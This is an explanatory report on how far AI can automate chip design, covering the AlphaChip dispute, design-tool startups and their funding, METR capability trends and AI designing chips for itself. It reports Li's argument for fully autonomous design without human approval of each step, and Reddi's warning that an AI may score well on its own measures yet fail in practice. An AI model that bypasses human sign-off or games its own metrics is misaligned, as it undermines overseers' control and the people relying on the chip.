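Igor Markov, a chip design researcher, went further in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024), arguing that the *Nature* paper had compared its method with weak baselines and left out details others would need to check it. Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, but the San Diego experiments don't depend on his argument.

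Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean wrote Google's main reply, *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024). They said the San Diego team had skipped the training on earlier sections, which they consider essential to the method. The team had also used half as many GPUs and about a twentieth as many of the programs that gather experience for the network, and had stopped training too early. Its test circuits used older process nodes than Google's. Google said that leaving out the starting positions did not hurt its own results.

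The missing training is a serious flaw in the reproduction, because the method is designed to learn from experience. The flaw was also hard for outsiders to avoid, because Google did not release a trained version until 2024 and the TPU sections used to train it remain private. The San Diego group later continued the argument by publishing an updated assessment with newer test circuits and a stronger annealing program.

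*Nature* attached a warning to the paper in September 2023 while it looked into the concerns, and withdrew a favourable commentary that Kahng had written in 2021. A year later it removed the warning and published an addendum with more detail on the method. It did not retract the paper. That outcome supports the paper's scientific standing, but it doesn't prove that AlphaChip beats the best alternative on every chip.

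Google and its critics may both be largely right. A program trained on one TPU's sections could do very well on the next TPU, which has similar ones, and poorly on unfamiliar public circuits. Which side is right hardly matters for Dally's forecast, because simulated annealing, which dates from the 1980s, is automatic too. If the critics are right, a better program for this step already existed. Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded a startup, Ricursive, to automate more of chip design.

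### AI that adjusts the tools

The most widespread AI in commercial chip design may be software that tunes the settings of place-and-route tools. These settings include how tightly to pack cells and how much to prioritize timing over congestion. Synopsys' DSO.ai uses reinforcement learning to try combinations of settings and keep the ones that give better circuits. Synopsys announced in February 2023 that customers had used DSO.ai in 100 commercial tape-outs. One customer, the memory maker SK hynix, reported a 15 percent reduction in cell area and a 5 percent smaller die.

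DSO.ai starts from finished RTL and doesn't change what the chip does or how its main blocks work together. But it automates a tedious job that engineers used to do by trial and error.

Cognichip has much more ambitious goals. When the startup introduced itself in May 2025, it aimed to halve development time and cut cost by 75 percent with an AI model trained specially for chip design. A customer's finished chip, with dates and staff numbers, would be much better evidence than these goals.

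### Who was in charge?

Engineers directed the work on all these chips. At OpenAI, they chose the architecture, selected the circuits for the models to improve, and worked with Broadcom to get the chip made. At Google, they gave AlphaChip the sections to arrange. The 65-nanometre processor that Chinese researchers generated from examples needed much less human design work, but it was a research chip.

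OpenAI says that engineers used its models to speed up their work on the Jalapeño chip. If the models had designed the chip alone, OpenAI would have had a strong commercial reason to announce it, because it sells those models.

The evidence for shorter schedules is better than the evidence for full automation, though AI's share of the savings is uncertain. For Jalapeño, OpenAI used AI but also assembled a new team, adopted an unusual design language and hired an experienced partner, and there is no version designed without AI to compare it with. The second generation may be more informative, because the team and the partner will have changed less while the models will be much better.

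## How soon do others expect full automation?

Startups that sell AI for chip design generally expect much faster change than Dally does. But few give a date, and experts remain in charge even in the most specific forecast.

### Forecasts from companies that sell the tools

Krishna and colleagues at Verkor predict that teams using their agent will tape out the most complex of today's designs in 3 to 6 months instead of 18 to 36. A team of 100 or more people that now works on one design would split into small groups, each taking a different product idea all the way to GDSII. Senior engineers would choose the architecture and the goals, and the agent would do almost everything else. Teams would probably have to do some verification work at the start, so that the agent has a test of the whole design to guide it as it writes the RTL.

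Verkor gives no year for its forecast and would profit if customers believed it. The forecast also falls short of end-to-end automation in the strict sense, because Krishna and colleagues expect experienced architects to remain critical. Dally could accept it and still think that fully automated GPU design is far away.

Nova Silicon, the startup behind the AnalogLayoutWorld benchmark, takes a bolder position. In *Agent-Orchestration in Autonomous Chip Design*, Li (2026) argues that only an autonomous system will change the business, because a person who has to approve or correct each step limits how fast the work can go. Without that limit, speed depends on the model, and Li expects design to be tens to hundreds of times faster than with a human in the loop.

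Li offers no measurements to support that range. Li's main worked example is choosing the width and length of each transistor in a small analog circuit, which Li says takes one person one day. Li concedes that most other tasks, including exploring architectures and refining specifications, are hard to define precisely, and that simulation is slow. By Amdahl's law, a hundredfold speedup is impossible if simulation and other work that AI can't accelerate make up more than 1 percent of today's schedule.

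Architect Labs used agents to design the Frostbite processor. Its chief executive, Ebrahim Hussain, calls for "a first-principles rethink of the entire design process" instead of forcing agents into workflows that people built for themselves, according to SiliconANGLE's *Architect Labs nabs $24M to speed up chip design projects with AI* (2026). The company hopes to sell to robotics startups and other businesses that don't normally develop chips.

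Ricursive, the startup from AlphaChip's creators, is aiming for a similar market. In *How Ricursive Intelligence's Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, its investor Sequoia Capital describes the goal as "designless" companies. Just as Nvidia sells chips without owning a factory, a designless company would have its own chips without employing chip designers. That doesn't require full automation, because Ricursive could employ the designers instead.

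Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* puts the average cost of a 3-nanometre design at $600 million to $650 million, of which 50 to 70 percent is labour. If AI did all that labour for free and other costs stayed the same, the design would still cost between $180 million and $325 million.

### What investors are paying for

Ricursive raised $300 million in January 2026 at a $4 billion valuation, according to Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese technology news site. ChipAgents has raised about $134 million, including $60 million in July, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia partner ChipAgents raises $60M for agentic chip design*. Architect Labs raised $24 million in its first round. Agentrys was founded by Mark Ren, who led the ChipNeMo project at Nvidia, according to Metinko's *Agentrys raises $24.5M for agentic chip design* (2026). The startup wants agents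 to handle the back-and-forth between RTL and layout that now involves several teams.

Another company, Vinci, is working on the slow tools that delay agents. It uses AI to simulate heat and other physical effects in chips, and it raised $250 million at a $1.5 billion valuation (Dina, 2026, *Chip simulation startup Vinci raises $250m at a $1.5bn valuation*).

Together these five companies have raised about $730 million, almost exactly what IBS estimates it costs to design one large 2-nanometre chip from scratch. Their investors don't need to believe full automation is near, because Huxiu puts the industry's yearly spending on chip design labour at more than $80 billion, and tools that saved a tenth of that would be worth $8 billion a year. Huxiu favours startups that fit agents into customers' existing workflows or sell training tasks to AI companies, and expects companies that design whole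 chips with AI to take longer to pay off.

Chip companies are also slow to trust new tools. Huxiu reports that in a typical trial, fewer than ten people share four or five licences, and the company watches the results for a year to 18 months before deciding whether to expand. On that schedule, a company that began testing a fully automatic system in December 2026 would decide between December 2027 and mid-2028. Adoption may be speeding up, though. ChipAgents says that its annual recurring revenue grew sixfold in the first half of 2026 and that more than 120 semiconductor companies have deployed its product.

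### Is Jeff Dean's new company going to design chips?

Dean, who shared the stage with Dally in March, left Google in August 2026 to found Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals. The company wants AI to propose experiments, run them and learn from the results. *Four Top Google Scientists Are Leaving to Start Their Own AI Company* (Small, 2026) named chip design among the fields the company could address, while Huxiu wrote that it would definitely be involved in chip design.

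Discovery Loop's own statements are less definite. The first goal in its launch announcement, reproduced in *Jeff Dean on Launching Discovery Loop* by Jacobs and Dean, is to automate machine learning research and engineering, followed by parts of the Grand Challenges, a list of 14 problems from the US National Academy of Engineering. The company's website mentions medicines, solar energy and clean water as examples. It includes TPUs and AlphaChip in the founders' past work but doesn't list chip design as a target.

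In *Our Seed Round*, Dean (2026) reported on 2 December that the company had raised $1.2 billion, more than the five chip startups combined. It had also run over 5,000 automated improvement loops, which work on its own models and infrastructure and on smaller problems for future projects. Chip design looks like a natural later project for this team, but Dean did not mention it.

FutureSearch's *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop Should Automate Chip Design First* gives the company a 21 percent chance of a recognised breakthrough in chip design by the end of 2028 if it makes the field its main focus. That was the highest figure of the six fields in the forecast, ahead of 17 percent for cybersecurity and 7 percent for medicines, where experiments depend on laboratories and clinics. FutureSearch also estimates that a declared focus makes success three to nine times as likely, which would put the chance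 without one at roughly 2 to 7 percent. A recognised breakthrough could fall far short of fully automated GPU design.

FutureSearch underestimated how quickly Discovery Loop would grow. Its central forecast was 20 employees besides the founders in June 2027, but the team had 43 people by December 2026. Hiring with $1.2 billion is much easier than making a scientific breakthrough, so this is only weak evidence that the research will also go faster than expected.

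### The case for keeping an architect in charge

Vijay Janapa Reddi, a computer architect at Harvard University, argues that a person must remain responsible for the design, however much AI does. He makes the case in *What the Architect Owns* (2026), a chapter of the online book *Architecture 2.0*. The book's running example is a request for a low-power RISC-V processor or accelerator for mobile extended reality, such as smart glasses. The chip must stay under 3 watts on a 3-nanometre node.

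The request leaves many decisions open, even though it looks precise. Someone has to choose which programs represent extended reality, which software the chip must run and which parts of the design the AI may change. The power limit is also easy to misjudge. A quick estimate of average power may be good enough to compare early ideas, but not to show that the chip can run at full load without overheating.

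Some of the missing information isn't written down anywhere. A packaging engineer may know that dividing the chip a certain way will disrupt its power supply, and a compiler specialist may know that the software can't use a proposed data layout. A good human architect asks these people. An AI that works only from written inputs may instead produce a design that scores very well on the AI's own measures but fails in practice. Reddi therefore wants architects to collect such knowledge and turn it into explicit rules before the AI starts.

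He also wants someone to have the power to say no before the company commits itself. In his example from medicine, researchers published methods that supposedly matched cancer patients to the right chemotherapy. By the time two outside statisticians found that the data were mislabelled and the methods worthless, 117 patients had joined trials that relied on them.

Reddi is promoting his own framework, but his commercial interest is less obvious than the startups'. His argument is mainly about responsibility, so it doesn't rule out AI doing the work. A company could let AI design an entire chip and still require a named person to accept or reject the result. The unwritten knowledge is a more practical obstacle, but it may be temporary, since an agent could also interview the packaging engineer.

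Architecture 2.0 accepts extensive automation in early exploration, where mistakes do little harm, and requires stronger evidence as a design approaches tape-out. Verkor forecasts a similar division of labour. The two differ more about how fast the work will go than about whether an architect will guide it.

### What the pace of AI would imply

AI has improved so quickly that a judgment from March 2026 may already be out of date. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, tracks this improvement with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it can complete half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable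 answers.

If that trend continued and applied to chips, models would reach the 32-bit processor in early 2029, because the roughly 5,000 hours people took to design it is 7.5 doublings beyond 27 hours. A GPU that takes 3,000 person-years, or six million hours, is almost 18 doublings away, which would take a little over five years, until early 2032. If each doubling took seven months instead, models would not reach the GPU until 2037.

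These dates are very rough. Verkor's agent finished VerCore, a somewhat simpler processor, in December 2025, so the dates may be too late for small designs with a clear specification. A GPU also consists of thousands of tasks that many agents could share, so no single agent would need to manage six million hours of work. But a 50% success rate is far too low when a mistake can mean paying for new masks.

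METR's newer tests also suggest that progress is uneven. In one, models had to design evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, said he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. Designing an evaluation means deciding what is worth measuring, which is a little like deciding what a verification plan should cover or which programs a GPU should run fastest.

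### Would chip design keep up with software?

Much of chip design resembles the work AI has improved at fastest, because RTL is code that tools can check automatically. Huxiu describes startups that already sell AI companies chip design tasks, with tools and scoring, for training their models. Krishna and colleagues attribute their agent's confusion about Verilog to training data that is mostly ordinary software. They expect the problem to disappear once the leading AI companies take chip design more seriously.

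However, the best training material is hard to get because real designs and the lessons from manufactured chips mostly stay inside chip companies. Huxiu doubts that even an AI company and an EDA vendor together have enough of it. An AI could learn what to avoid from failed designs, but these are especially scarce because companies seldom keep records of them.

Architecture 2.0 proposes a way to share failures without revealing secrets. If a company can't wire a new cache because too many connections crowd into one area, it could translate the problem to ASAP7, the academic kit that Verkor used, and publish that version without the factory's confidential rules. Ricursive's investor is betting instead on synthetic data, or AI-generated designs for training. These could provide plenty of practice, but they wouldn't include the packaging engineer's knowledge.

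Slow tools also hold back chip design agents. Huxiu notes that a software agent can often test a change in minutes, while a chip design agent may wait days to learn whether a change helped. Faster simulation, like the kind Vinci sells, would narrow this gap.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that the recent speedup may not extend to tasks where correctness is harder to verify. In chip design, those would include choosing the architecture.

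### How long a chip takes to reach a data centre

Dean has noted that chips reach data centres about two years after a project starts. OpenAI's Jalapeño fits that figure. Its design took about a year from the architecture concept to tape-out in November 2025, and OpenAI planned about 13 more months for manufacture, testing, revision and installation.

On that schedule, even if design were instant, the total would only fall from two years to 13 months. If design took three months, the low end of Verkor's forecast, the total would be 16 months.

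Jalapeño's design was unusually quick, and slower projects have more to gain from automation. According to an expert cited in the Huxiu analysis, a complex logic chip takes about two years to design, including 12 to 14 months for RTL and functional verification. With another 13 months after tape-out, the project would take 37 months, and instant design would make it 2.8 times as fast.

Better designs could also shorten the second part, because teams now spend months of it finding faults and preparing a corrected version. An AI that got the chip right the first time would save much of that work, but somebody would still have to make, package, test and install the chips.

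### AI that designs its own chips

Full automation could create a feedback loop in which AI designs better chips and those chips train and run better AI. Sequoia Capital expects faster design to let chips and models develop together. Companies must now predict years ahead what their chips will run. According to Huxiu, AI sometimes changes so much in that time that the finished chip's architecture no longer suits it.

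If each generation of chips does twice as much work per watt, releasing a new one every 13 months instead of every 24 would raise annual efficiency growth from about 41 percent to about 90 percent. That assumes each generation still brings a doubling, which is doubtful because part of the gain comes from new process nodes and memory that faster design wouldn't bring any sooner.

AI can improve itself much faster through software. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR examined this at Anthropic and concluded that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing AI research. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment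 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The software loop may eventually need more hardware. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks whether AI progress would keep accelerating if computing power stayed fixed. He argues that the doubling at Anthropic shows that a shortage of computing power is not yet preventing such gains, but thinks a shortage could still slow progress later. If it did, automated chip design would become much more valuable, though each new generation of chips would still have to wait for factories and data centres.
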